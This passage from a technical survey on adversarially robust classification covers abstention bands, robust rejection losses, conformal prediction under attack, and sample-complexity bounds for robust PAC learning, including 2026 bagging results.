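Counting the clerk's time removes most of the apparent saving. The band is still worthwhile if the attacker alters every cheque, but it costs more than it saves if the attacker alters fewer than about one in five. When every cheque is altered, the band with the lowest total cost extends 0.69 from the midpoint. Chow's rule gives the same band for classes centred at $-1$ and 1, which is in effect where the attacker moves them.

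Chen and colleagues build the cost of forced abstentions into the objective. They charge a rejection loss $\ell(r)$ between 0 and 1 for abstaining on an input that the attacker has moved by a distance $r$. A wrong label costs 1, and the attacker chooses whichever alteration does the most damage. The average damage is the total robust loss. They study losses that are high for small alterations and never rise as $r$ grows, because a classifier should be able to cope with a tiny change, while abstaining may be the best it can do after a large one. There are two main forms:

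- The step loss is 1 if $r \leq \alpha_0\varepsilon$ and 0 otherwise, so abstentions are free only beyond a fraction $\alpha_0$ of the budget.
- The ramp loss is $(1 - r/\varepsilon)^t$, which declines smoothly from 1 for an unaltered input to 0 at the full budget.

Results for a method called CCAT show why such a measure is necessary. On MNIST with a budget of 0.4, CCAT rejected just 1.8% of clean images, and 75.5% of images counted as robust when forced abstentions were not penalized. Yet Chen and colleagues could make it abstain on 99.3% of images with a change of no more than 0.02. At a budget of 0.3, its total robust loss was 0.168 when the only rejections penalized were those of clean images, and 0.926 when rejections of images perturbed by up to 5% of the budget were penalized too. The boundary-distance rule had a loss of 0.039 in both cases.

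They also prove a bound for that rule. Let the band extend $\delta\varepsilon$ from the boundary, and charge for abstentions up to $\alpha\varepsilon$. The error is then at most the original classifier's robust error at the budget

$$\max\{(\alpha+\delta)\,\varepsilon,\; (1-\delta)\,\varepsilon\}.$$

The first term covers inputs that the attacker can push into the band with a small move, and the second covers inputs that the attacker can push across it. The best band balances the two at $\delta = (1-\alpha)/2$. In the Gaussian example, this gives an error of 6.7% if only abstentions on unaltered inputs count as errors, 10.6% if abstentions on inputs moved by up to half the budget also count, and 15.9% if all abstentions count. In the last case the best band has zero width, so abstaining does not reduce the error.

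The bound can be zero if every correctly labelled input lies well away from the boundary. For example, if the classifier makes no natural errors and every input is at least $\frac34\varepsilon$ from the boundary, then with an abstention band of $\frac14\varepsilon$ it correctly labels every input perturbed by up to $\frac12\varepsilon$. For larger perturbations within the budget $\varepsilon$, it either labels the input correctly or abstains.

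The step and ramp losses penalise abstention according to whether the classifier could reasonably have answered, rather than how much work the abstention creates. A clerk spends the same time on a rejected cheque however much the attacker changed it, so a constant loss is more appropriate there, and the definition of total robust loss permits one. The choice of loss can change which method is best. On MNIST, under a ramp loss with $t = 2$, the boundary-distance rule did worse than plain confidence-based rejection (0.133 against 0.075) because it tends to abstain on heavily changed images that confidence-based rejection labels correctly.

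### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

A designer can tune the threshold in each of the rules so far on held-out data, but tuning alone gives no guarantee for new inputs. Split conformal prediction gives a guarantee that holds for any data distribution and any classifier, however poor. The learner trains a classifier on one part of its labelled data and uses the rest, the calibration set, to choose the threshold.

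The method requires a score $S(x,y)$ that is high when label $y$ fits input $x$ badly. A common choice is 1 minus the probability the network gives $y$. For a new input, the method outputs the set of labels whose scores don't exceed a threshold. A set with one label is an ordinary answer. A set such as {cat, dog} is a partial abstention, since it excludes the other labels but doesn't choose between these two. A set of all the labels is a complete abstention.

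Suppose the learner has 99 calibration points and wants 90% coverage, meaning that the set contains the true label with 90% probability. It computes the score of each point's true label and sorts the 99 scores. For a new input from the same distribution, the true label's score is equally likely to fall in any of 100 positions among these 99: below the lowest, between any two neighbours, or above the highest. The new score is therefore at or below the 90th smallest score with 90% probability, so the 90th smallest score is the right threshold. In general, for $n$ points and coverage $1-\alpha$, the threshold is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest score.

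The 90% is an average over calibration sets as well as inputs. With 99 calibration points, coverage varies from set to set with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With 9,999, the standard deviation falls to 0.3 percentage points.

#### Allowing for an attack

An attacker can raise the true label's score above the threshold. In *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022) found that when the ordinary method had a coverage target of 90%, attacks reduced its coverage to 27% on CIFAR-10, 29% on CIFAR-100 (100 labels) and 38% on ImageNet (1,000 labels).

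Their remedy is to find $M$, the most that an attack can raise any score, and add it to the threshold. If the true label's score on the clean input was below the old threshold, its score on the altered input is below the new one. Coverage under attack is therefore at least as high as the ordinary method's coverage on clean inputs.

For the two Gaussian classes, let the score of "negative" be $x$ and that of "positive" be $-x$. An attacker with a budget of 1 can raise either score by at most 1, so $M = 1$. With plenty of calibration data and a coverage target of 97.7%, the ordinary threshold is 0 and the enlarged one is 1. The prediction set then contains both labels for inputs between $-1$ and 1, the same band as in the opening example. A classifier that answers only when the set contains a single label can be wrong only if the true label is missing, so its robust error is at most 2.3%.

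In this calculation the calibration sample determines the old threshold, but $M$ depends only on the score and the budget, so more calibration data does not reduce the enlargement, though it does make the coverage more predictable.

For a neural network, $M$ is normally unknown and can be very large. Gendler and colleagues replace the score with its average over many copies of the input with random normal noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ (randomised smoothing). After a further transformation by $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution function, the smoothed score can change by at most $\varepsilon/\sigma$ when the input moves a Euclidean distance $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.125$ and $\sigma = 0.25$, this limit is 0.5, so an attacker could raise an average score of 0.50 to at most 0.69, or one of 0.90 to 0.96. More noise reduces $M$ but makes the network less accurate,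 and both affect the size of the sets. In the experiments, smoothing alone raised coverage under attack to between 87% and 88%, and the enlarged threshold raised it to slightly above 90% but produced larger sets.

#### The gap in the first guarantee

The smoothed score can't be computed exactly, so Gendler and colleagues estimated it from 256 noisy copies of each input on CIFAR-10. Yan, Romano and Weng (2024) pointed out in *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* that Gendler and colleagues' proof doesn't allow for the estimation error. One could bound the error for every calibration point, but the probability that all the bounds hold falls quickly as the number of points grows. If each of 10,000 bounds holds with a probability of 99.9%, and the errors are independent, the probability that they all hold is less than 1 in 20,000.

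The repair by Yan and colleagues is to treat the 256-copy estimate itself as the score. Conformal prediction permits random scores, provided that the learner computes them in the same way for calibration and test inputs. The error then matters for only two quantities, the clean test input's score and the altered one's. Each bound may fail with a small probability $\beta$, so the method aims for coverage of $1 - \alpha + 2\beta$ and allows an error of

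$$b = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

in each estimate, where $N$ is the number of noisy copies. For $N = 256$ and $\beta = 0.001$, $b$ is about 0.12.

This allowance is large relative to the scores, which range only from 0 to 1. With $\varepsilon/\sigma = 0.5$, every possible label qualifies once the ordinary threshold is above about 0.64. For the simple probability score, this happens if the network's probability for the true label, averaged over the noise, is below 36% for more than about a tenth of the calibration points. The corrected method returned every label on all three data sets, which satisfies the guarantee but gives no information about the true label.

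Yan and colleagues then changed the score. Their main technique uses 500 further held-out examples to replace each score with its rank, then stretches the scale so that few scores lie just above the threshold and adding $M$ lets in fewer extra labels. They also trained networks with set size as part of the objective, and used a sharper bound on the estimation error for ImageNet. The table gives average set sizes for the probability score at 90% coverage.

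| Data set | Budget | Corrected method alone | Best improved version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.125 | 10 of 10 labels | 2.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.125 | 100 of 100 | 18.3 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 59.1 |

On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of noisy copies from 256 to 4,096 reduced the average number of labels further, from 2.3 to 1.8. These perturbation budgets are small. If colour values run from 0 to 1, changing each of an image's 3,072 values by 8/255 moves it a Euclidean distance of 1.74, about 14 times the budget for CIFAR-10.

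#### Smaller sets and cheaper guarantees

Later work has tried to make the sets smaller, reduce the computation, or both. One approach is to weaken the guarantee. *Probabilistically robust conformal prediction* (2023), by Subhankar Ghosh and colleagues, requires coverage for most perturbations instead of all. For each calibration point, it takes a high quantile of the scores over perturbations of that point, and then it takes a quantile of those values across the points. This may suit random disturbances such as camera noise, but a deliberate attacker will look for the perturbations that aren't covered.

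Another approach is to calculate the worst score directly. In *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction*, Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) use software that proves limits on a network's outputs over a whole neighbourhood. In their experiments, coverage was above the target in every case and the prediction regions were smaller than those of earlier methods. Unlike smoothing, this approach requires access to the network's internals. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) also lists methods that use networks with a built-in limit on how fast their outputs can change, and methods that train directly for small sets under attack. Set size needs separate attention because a coverage guarantee doesn't limit it, and an attacker can still try to force a partial abstention by adding labels to the set.

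Smoothing now requires much less computation. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, report that earlier methods needed about 10,000 noisy copies of each input to keep the prediction sets acceptably small. Their method produces smaller sets with far fewer copies. In a follow-up, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025) show that even a single noisy copy gives some robustness.

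In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), the same three researchers, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, apply the idea directly to the decision whether to answer. They replace a computationally demanding test, which approves a prediction only if no permitted change to the input could alter it, with one that needs little computation, such as a confidence threshold. They use held-out inputs to set the threshold so that false approvals stay below a chosen rate on average. A false approval occurs when the test accepts a prediction that the attacker has changed. The held-out inputs need no labels because the guarantee concerns only whether an attack changes the prediction. The test may therefore approve a prediction that was already wrong before any attack.

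To allow for the attack, one version of their rule calibrates to a stricter rate. For a limit of 5%, a budget of 0.14 and noise of 0.5, the formula for normal noise gives a rate of

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(0.05) - \tfrac{0.14}{0.5}\right) \approx 2.7\%$$

on noisy but otherwise unaltered inputs. The table compares the methods on ImageNet with these settings.

| Test | Predictions approved | Network runs per image |
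|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | 70.1% | 2,000 |
| Cheap test alone | 56.1% | 51 |
| Cheap test, then smoothing if it declines | 72.4% | 829 |

The low-compute test's measured error was 2.3%, below the permitted 5%. It uses a fortieth of the compute that smoothing does, but abstains on 44% of images, compared with 30% for smoothing. Smoothing's guarantee holds for each image separately, up to a small chance of sampling error, whereas the low-compute test's guarantee holds on average over images and calibration sets.

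The threshold doesn't need to be enlarged if the score depends only on features that the attacker can't change. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) takes this approach to detecting attacks on computer networks, where an intruder controls only some features of the traffic. The attack then doesn't change the score, so $M = 0$ and the ordinary guarantee still holds. However, the method finds the unchangeable features by experiment, and the guarantee fails if it mistakenly includes one that an intruder can control.

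All these conformal guarantees assume that the clean input is drawn at random in the same way as the calibration data, and that the attacker only alters it afterwards. Attackers may also tamper with the calibration data, and *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) mentions work on prediction sets that withstand this. An attacker who can choose the clean input has a simpler attack, which the average guarantee doesn't cover. A false-approval rate of 5% may mean that one image in twenty is vulnerable to every attempt and the rest to none, in which case an attacker who finds a vulnerable image can submit it repeatedly and succeed every time.

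## Learning a robust classifier that must always answer

Every rule in the last three sections could abstain on an input that looked risky. Some systems have nobody to pass such inputs to, so their classifier has to label everything. The learner can then only choose the shape of the decision regions, and this section covers how many samples it needs to choose well. Until the summer of 2026, the best known guarantee required a sample size that could grow exponentially with the VC dimension. Two papers have since reduced it to the same order as learning without an attacker.

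### The learning problem

The standard framework is PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct", which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, adapted it to attacks on test inputs. The learner receives $m$ clean labelled examples, drawn independently from an unknown distribution, and knows the perturbation set $U(x)$ of every input. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it must output a classifier $\hat h$ with

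$$R_U(\hat h) \leq \inf_{h\in H} R_U(h) + \varepsilon,$$

where $H$ is the hypothesis class. (From here on, $\varepsilon$ is the permitted excess error again, not the attacker's budget.) The hypothesis class is robustly learnable if, for every $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, some finite $m$ is enough for every distribution. In the realizable case, the infimum is zero.

The perturbation sets can be anything, not just small balls around each input. If $U(x)$ contains only $x$, the problem is ordinary learning, so a bound that holds for all perturbation sets can't be lower than the ordinary one. The guarantee is relative to the best classifier in $H$, so it doesn't conflict with the failure of forced classifiers under random-direction attack, where that classifier fails too.

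### Why a perfect fit to the sample can fail

The obvious method is to pick the classifier in $H$ with the lowest robust error on the sample. We call this classifier a robust fit. For neural networks, adversarial training is an approximate way to find one.

The corresponding method works for ordinary error because, when the class has finite VC dimension and the sample is large enough, every classifier in the class has sample error close to its true error. This can fail for robust error. A single misclassified point in $U(x)$ makes a classifier vulnerable at $x$, so two classifiers that differ at only a few isolated points can be vulnerable on completely different inputs.

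Montasser and colleagues turn this into a counterexample. Take 300 inputs whose perturbation sets don't overlap, all with the true label "positive". For each way of choosing 100 of the 300, let $H$ contain one classifier that labels everything positive except one point in the perturbation set of each chosen input. No two classifiers share a negative point. The VC dimension of $H$ is therefore 1. Labeling two points in all four ways would require one classifier that labels both negative and another that labels only the first negative, but each point is negative for at most one classifier.

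Suppose that only 200 of the 300 inputs ever occur, each equally often. One classifier in $H$ has its weak spots at exactly the 100 inputs that never occur, so its robust error is zero. A sample of size 100 contains about 79 different inputs. A proper learner can avoid classifiers that are vulnerable at those inputs, but it has no information about which of the other 221 occur. Whichever of the remaining classifiers it picks, the robust error is zero on the sample and about 27% on average over new inputs.

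Montasser and colleagues prove that, with $3m$ inputs and $m$ samples, every proper learner has a robust error above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7 on some such distribution. They then combine the examples for all values of $m$ into one hypothesis class, still of VC dimension 1, that no proper learner can learn robustly, however many samples it gets.

In the 300-input example, the classifier that labels everything positive has no robust error, but it isn't in $H$. An improper learner can produce it by taking a majority vote of any three different classifiers in $H$. No two of them label the same input negative, so at least two of the three label each input positive.

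### The improper learner of 2019

Montasser and colleagues proved that some such vote always works when the VC dimension $d$ is finite. Their bound also depends on the dual VC dimension $d^*$, which swaps the roles of inputs and classifiers. It is the size of the largest set of classifiers for which the inputs produce every possible pattern of labels. The dual dimension is about $d$ for linear separators. It is never more than $2^{d+1}-1$, but some hypothesis classes reach that limit.

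In the realizable case, the learner works as follows:

1. Choose a subsample size $n$ of order $d$, and compute a robust fit for every subsample of $n$ training examples.
2. Replace each training example by all its altered versions, with the same label. This set may be infinite, but if two altered inputs have the same true label and every fit treats them alike, one of them is enough. At most about $(m/d)^{d\,d^*}$ points remain, leaving constants aside.
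3. Run boosting on these points. In each round, pick a fit whose weighted error is below 1/3, then increase the weight of the points it gets wrong. Such a fit always exists, because $n$ random draws from the weighted points come from at most $n$ training examples, and a robust fit to those examples labels all the drawn points correctly. After enough rounds, at least 5/9 of the chosen fits are right on every point.
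4. Keep a sample of order $d^*$ of the chosen fits, which is enough for the majority to stay right everywhere, and output their majority vote.

The vote has no robust error on the training sample. To show that it also does well on new inputs, the proof uses compression. Each fit depends on only $n$ examples, so the whole vote can be reconstructed from $k$ of the $m$ examples, with $k$ of order $d\,d^*$. For any fixed choice of $k$ examples, the other $m-k$ serve as a fresh test. A classifier with robust error above $\varepsilon$ passes that test with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^{m-k}$, and there are at most $m^k$ choices. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the robust error is therefore at most

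$$\frac{k\ln m + \ln(1/\delta)}{m-k}.$$

This leads to a sample complexity of order

$$\frac{d\,d^*}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{d\,d^*}{\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{1}{\delta},$$

which is exponential in $d$ when $d^*$ is. In the agnostic case, the learner first finds the largest part of the sample that some classifier fits robustly and boosts on that part. The bound then has $\varepsilon^2$ in place of $\varepsilon$ and more logarithms.

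Nobody knew whether the exponential growth was unavoidable or an artifact of the proof. In 2022, the same three authors introduced a measure that determines which combinations of hypothesis class and perturbation sets are robustly learnable. They conjectured that this measure is at most a constant times $d$.

### Bagging needs only linearly many samples

The conjecture is true. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, proved it in August with a much simpler learner. Bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996, trains the same method on many random resamples of the data and takes a vote. Here the method is the robust fit:

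1. Pick a number $t$ at random between $m/4$ and $m-1$.
2. Draw $t$ examples, with replacement, from the first $t$ training examples.
3. Compute a robust fit to them.
4. Repeat this a number of times of order $d^* + \log(1/\delta)$, and output the majority vote.

In the realizable case, the robust error is at most of order $(d + \log(1/\delta))/m$, so $m$ needs to be only of order $(d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$.

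The proof rests on the difference between attacking one classifier and attacking a vote. Against one robust fit, the attacker can look for that classifier's own weak spot. To defeat the vote, the attacker needs a single altered input that fools half of the fits at once. Suppose that, before anyone draws a sample, we fix one altered version $\phi(x)$ of every input $x$. Labelling $\phi(x)$ correctly is then an ordinary learning problem with VC dimension at most $d$, and a robust fit always labels $\phi(x)$ correctly for the examples it was trained on. By a known result about ordinary learning,

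$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\Pr_S\big(\hat f_S(\phi(x)) \neq y\big)^2\right] \leq c\,\frac{d}{m},$$

where $\hat f_S$ is the robust fit to a random sample $S$ of size $m$ and $c$ is a constant. This is true for every $\phi$, including the one that picks, for each $x$, the altered version that the largest share of fits get wrong. So only a fraction of order $d/m$ of inputs have an altered version that fools half of the fits. The argument fails for a single fit, because the attacker's best $\phi$ would then depend on the sample.

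The learner has only one sample, so it has to resample. A resample of $m-1$ draws from $m$ examples leaves out any given example with probability at least $1/e$, or 37%. A fit to a resample that includes the example is correct on it, so the fits that leave it out err on it at most $e$ times as often as the fits do overall. The vote therefore does almost as well on new inputs as we would expect from the calculation for fresh samples. Varying $t$ turns this average guarantee into one that holds with high probability.

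For the agnostic case, Montasser reuses the boosting method of 2019, which leaves an excess error of order $\sqrt{(d\log^2 m + \log(1/\delta))/m}$.

### A counting proof and a learned threshold

In *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, published in September, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) independently proved the realizable result and removed the extra logarithms from the agnostic one. Their method, binomial bagging, keeps each training example with probability 1/2. The exact version computes a robust fit for each of the $2^m$ subsets of the sample and takes the majority vote.

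In the realizable case, the proof consists entirely of counting the hard examples among any $m$ examples that some classifier in $H$ fits robustly. An example is hard if the vote trained on the other $m-1$ mislabels some altered version of it. Hanneke and Shaeiri fix one such version for each hard example and show that the number of hard examples, $q$, is at most $60d$, however large $m$ is.

1. For each hard example, at least half of the subsets that omit it produce a fit that mislabels its altered version. Those are at least a quarter of all subsets, so a randomly chosen subset's fit errs on at least $q/4$ of the altered versions on average.
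2. It follows that at least 1/16 of all subsets produce fits that err on $q/5$ or more of them. With fewer such subsets, the average would be below $q/4$.
3. A hypothesis class of VC dimension $d$ can produce at most $(eq/d)^d$ different patterns of errors on $q$ points, if $q$ is at least $d$. Some pattern with at least $q/5$ errors must therefore come from at least $2^m / \big(16\,(eq/d)^d\big)$ subsets.
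4. A robust fit makes no error on altered versions of its own training examples. Every subset that produces this pattern must omit all the examples on which the pattern has an error, and at most $2^{m-q/5}$ subsets do.
5. Comparing the two counts gives $2^{q/5} \leq 16\,(eq/d)^d$, which is false once $q$ reaches $60d$.

Because the examples are drawn independently, a new input is as likely to be hard as any other, so the vote's expected robust error is at most $60d/(m+1)$.

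In the agnostic case, a fixed majority threshold is too crude. Hanneke and Shaeiri instead compute the share of fits that answer "positive" and average it over training sets consisting of the first $t$ examples, for every $t$ from a third to two thirds of the sample. They then use the last third as held-out data to choose the threshold with the lowest robust error. Earlier sections tuned an abstention threshold similarly, but this threshold separates "positive" from "negative".

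The proof compares the errors on the examples that a random subset keeps and those that it omits. On the kept examples, the fit makes no more robust errors than the best classifier for the full sample would. The difference between the two groups is at most of order $\sqrt{dm}$, because a hypothesis class of VC dimension $d$ can't match random coin flips more closely than that. If the analysis forgives a small loss $\alpha$ on every example, the term $\sqrt{dm}$ shrinks to $d/\alpha$, which no longer grows with the sample. Choosing the best $\alpha$ at the end gives

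$$R_U(\hat h) \leq R^* + C\left(\sqrt{\frac{R^*\,(d+\log(1/\delta))}{m}} + \frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{m}\right),$$

where $R^*$ is the lowest robust error in $H$ and $C$ is a constant. A sample of order $(d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ is therefore always enough, and fewer examples are enough when $R^*$ is small.

Montasser used ChatGPT and Codex in developing several of the paper's ideas and proofs. Hanneke and Shaeiri say their paper's main technical ideas came from a long exchange among themselves, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro and Fable 5.

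### The bounds on one set of numbers

The table uses $d = 10$ and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, with every unspecified constant set to 1.

| Bound | Realizable | Agnostic |
|---|---|---|
| 2019, $d^* = 10$ | 15,000 | 11 million |
| 2019, $d^* = 2{,}047$ | 5.3 million | 14 billion |
| August 2026 | 260 | 730,000 |
| September 2026 | 260 | 5,200 |
| Ordinary learning | 260 | 5,200 |

The rows are meaningful only relative to each other, since the true constants are well above 1. The count above, which has explicit constants, requires 12,000 examples for an expected robust error of 5%. Solving its last inequality exactly for $d = 10$ reduces this to about 7,000.

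These bounds are consistent with the first section's example of two normal distributions in $k$ dimensions, where an attacker raises the number of samples needed from a constant to about $\sqrt{k}$. That is still below the distribution-free bound for linear separators, which is of order $k$ with or without an attacker. An attacker can make an easy distribution require more samples, but not more than a difficult distribution already requires without one.

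### When a single classifier is enough

A vote is harder to store, run and inspect than one member of $H$, so it's useful to know when a proper learner is enough. If each input has at most $k$ altered versions, a single robust fit succeeds with about $d\log(k)/\varepsilon$ samples in the realizable case. For digital images, $k$ is finite but enormous. If each of 3,072 colour values can move by up to 8 steps in either direction, $\ln k$ is about 8,700, and the bound for a single fit is about 8,700 times the bound for a vote. Montasser and colleagues showed that proper learners sometimes can't avoid a factor of $\log k$.

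Another case depends on the shape of the hypothesis class. Its projection number is the smallest $k_p \geq 2$ for which the following always works: given any collection of classifiers from $H$, some member of $H$ agrees with their majority wherever fewer than a share $1/k_p$ of them dissent. For thresholds on a line, $k_p = 2$, because the median threshold is itself the majority vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that a proper learner then needs a number of samples of order

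$$\frac{k_p\,d\log k_p + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

No finite $k_p$ works for the combined counterexample of 2019. Each classifier in $H$ is negative at its own private point, but the majority vote of a large collection of these classifiers can be positive at every private point, with nearly all of them positive at each one.

### What the bounds leave out

**Computation.** The 2019 learner needs on the order of $m^d$ robust fits. With $d = d^* = 10$, the table's 15,000 samples, and constants again set to 1, that is about $6\times10^{41}$ fits, whereas the August method needs about 13. The August method's fits are independent, so they can run in parallel, unlike those in boosting. Exact binomial bagging is infeasible because it needs $2^m$ fits, but a modest number of random subsets gives the same guarantee in the realizable case.

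The dependence on $d^*$ can't be removed. Montasser constructs cases with $d^* = 2^{d+1}-1$ in which any learner that makes fewer than $d^*$ calls to a robust-fitting routine has a robust error above 20% with probability at least 1/3, regardless of the number of samples. With so few fits, some pair of inputs with opposite correct labels always gets the same label from every fit, and the learner has no way to determine which input is which. For $d = 10$ that means at least 2,047 fits, whereas a vote of three is enough in ordinary learning. In the worst case, the learner therefore avoids needing exponentially many samples but needs exponentially many fits.

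Each robust fit may itself be hard to compute. In *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro build a robust learner by repeatedly calling an ordinary one. The number of calls grows with the logarithm of the number of perturbations per input, and they prove that this growth is unavoidable. For the images above, the base-2 logarithm is about 12,600.

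**Large networks.** ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, and the VC dimension of deep networks is typically at least on the order of the number of weights. No bound in the table is informative for such a network trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. The 2026 results could still help in choosing a training method. During adversarial training, robust error often starts to rise on new images while it keeps falling on the training images, and Hanneke and Shaeiri ask whether a vote among networks trained on random halves of the data would help.

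More samples reduce only a classifier's excess robust error over $R^*$, the best robust error in the hypothesis class. In the last section's example of two normal distributions, a classifier that must always answer could not match the low robust error of one that abstains near the midpoint, however much data it had. Learning takes fewer samples when $R^*$ is small. With the table's settings, the September bound requires 260 samples when $R^*$ is zero, about 400 when it is 1% and 970 when it is 10%.

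**Particular perturbation sets.** The bounds are for the worst-case $U$, and a particular $U$ may require far fewer examples. In an extreme case, $H$ contains every possible classifier and the attacker can turn any input into any other. Only the two constant classifiers can then be robust, so in the realizable case one example is enough to identify the correct one, even though $d$ is infinite. The exact sample complexity for each combination of $H$ and $U$ is an open problem. All of these learners also need to know $U$ to compute a robust fit. A later section covers rules that don't require this knowledge.

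### Replacing labels with unlabelled training data

Labels usually cost more to collect than inputs. Attias, Hanneke and Mansour (2022), in *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability*, show that most of the examples used to learn a robust classifier can be unlabelled. These unlabelled inputs are clean draws from the training distribution, unlike the possibly altered test inputs discussed in a later section.

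Unlabelled inputs help because they show where a robust classifier must not change its label. In the 300-input example, a learner that knew which 200 inputs occur could find the right classifier without any labels, because every other classifier in $H$ changes its label within the perturbation set of at least one of them. The number of labels needed depends on $\mathrm{VC}_U$, a variant of the VC dimension. $\mathrm{VC}_U$ is the largest number of inputs whose perturbation sets $H$ can label in every possible way while giving all the points in each set the same label. It is never larger than $d$, and it is zero in the 300-input example.

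The algorithm of Attias and colleagues has four steps:

1. For each classifier in $H$, mark every input whose perturbation set gets conflicting labels as an automatic mistake. This reduces the VC dimension from $d$ to $\mathrm{VC}_U$.
2. Use the labelled examples to learn a classifier with an ordinary error of at most $\varepsilon/3$. It may be very easy to attack.
3. Let this classifier label a large unlabelled sample.
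4. Run an agnostic robust learner on the result.

In the realizable case, the labels from step 3 are wrong on at most $\varepsilon/3$ of inputs, so the best classifier in $H$ has a robust error of at most $\varepsilon/3$ on them. The robust learner may add $\varepsilon/3$, and returning to the true labels adds another $\varepsilon/3$, for a total of $\varepsilon$. The number of labels is of order

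$$\frac{\mathrm{VC}_U}{\varepsilon}\log^2\frac{\mathrm{VC}_U}{\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

Step 4 can use any agnostic robust learner, so the September result improves the method directly. The best robust error at that step is at most $\varepsilon/3$, the range in which the bound with $R^*$ is most useful. The unlabelled sample shrinks from about $d\,d^*/\varepsilon$ to order $(d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$.

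The same progress has reduced the method's advantage over fully labelled learning. In 2022, even a simpler version of the method from Attias and colleagues, with an ordinary learner in step 2, needed only about $d$ labels, where earlier results required exponentially many. A fully supervised learner now also needs only order $d$, so that advantage is gone. The gap between $d$ and $\mathrm{VC}_U$ remains. For some hypothesis classes with $\mathrm{VC}_U = 0$, a supervised learner provably needs arbitrarily many labels, while the semi-supervised learner needs a number that depends only on $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$.

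The saving can be modest in less extreme cases. Consider linear separators for inputs with 3,072 coordinates and a length of at most 1, so $d = 3{,}073$. Against an attacker who can move inputs a distance $\gamma$, $\mathrm{VC}_U$ is about $1/\gamma^2$. For $\gamma = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the formula gives about 19,000 labels, compared with 61,000 for the supervised bound. For $\gamma = 0.1$, the squared logarithm raises the number of labels to 116,000, so the bound no longer gives any saving.

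In the agnostic case, the method guarantees only a robust error of at most $3R^* + \varepsilon$. The first classifier mislabels about $R^*$ of the unlabelled inputs, which raises the best achievable robust error on those labels to $2R^*$, and measuring error against the true labels instead adds another $R^*$. If $R^*$ is 10%, the guarantee is 30% plus $\varepsilon$. Attias and colleagues prove that a learner with order $\mathrm{VC}_U$ labels can't in general guarantee less than about $1.5R^*$, even if it knows the distribution of inputs exactly. The best possible factor is between about 1.5 and 3, but its exact value is unknown. Reaching $R^* + \varepsilon$ can take as many labels as supervised learning.

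### Tolerance after 2026

Before the bagging results, another way to reduce the sample size was to relax the goal. In tolerant robust learning, which Hassan Ashtiani, Vinayak Pathak and Ruth Urner introduced, the attacker can move an input up to a distance $r$, but the learner only has to match the best classifier in $H$ against a stronger attacker with reach $(1+\alpha)r$. For inputs with $p$ coordinates, the best earlier bound in the realizable case was, up to logarithmic factors,

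$$\frac{d\,\big(\log d + p\log(1+1/\alpha)\big) + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

With 3,072 coordinates and a tolerance of 10%, the factor multiplying $d$ is about 7,400. The August result replaces this factor with a constant and holds without any tolerance. Any learner that competes with the best classifier at reach $r$ also meets the tolerant goal, which is easier.

Tolerance may still allow simpler classifiers. Hanneke and Shaeiri cite tolerant learners whose output closely resembles a single member of $H$ and whose sample complexity is roughly linear in $d$. A tolerant version of the single robust fit also works under extra geometric conditions. But a strictly proper learner can fail even with tolerance and a VC dimension of 1.

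## Predicting only where all consistent classifiers agree

The learners in the last section take a majority vote, but a learner that may abstain can require unanimity. It predicts a label only when every classifier in the version space gives the input that label. In the realizable case, the version space contains the classifier that produced the true labels, so every prediction is correct with certainty, not just with high probability, wherever the input came from. El-Yaniv and Wiener call this perfect selective classification.

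Among rules that never err, the one that predicts only where all classifiers in the version space agree answers most often. If a rule labels an input on which two of these classifiers disagree, it could be wrong, because either classifier could be the true one. A designer can therefore improve any other abstention rule by replacing its abstentions with the version space's label wherever its classifiers all agree. El-Yaniv and Wiener did this for linear classifiers that abstain near their boundary, and got a better trade-off between errors and abstentions.

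### How fast the disagreement region shrinks

El-Yaniv and Wiener extend the first section's bound for thresholds, an abstention rate of about $2/m$ after $m$ examples, to any finite hypothesis class. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the rate is at most

$$\frac{|H|\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}.$$

The corresponding bound on an ordinary learner's error has $\ln|H|$ in place of $|H|\ln 2$. With 1,000 classifiers and $\delta = 0.05$, an ordinary learner needs about 1,000 examples for an error of 1%, while the unanimous rule needs about 70,000 for an abstention rate of 1%. The gap is real and doesn't just come from the proof. Suppose each of the 1,000 classifiers labels a different single point positive and everything else negative. A negative example at one of these points rules out only one classifier. Until the positive point appears in the data, the unanimous rule has to abstain on every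 one of these points that hasn't appeared, although answering "negative" everywhere would be wrong at just one of them.

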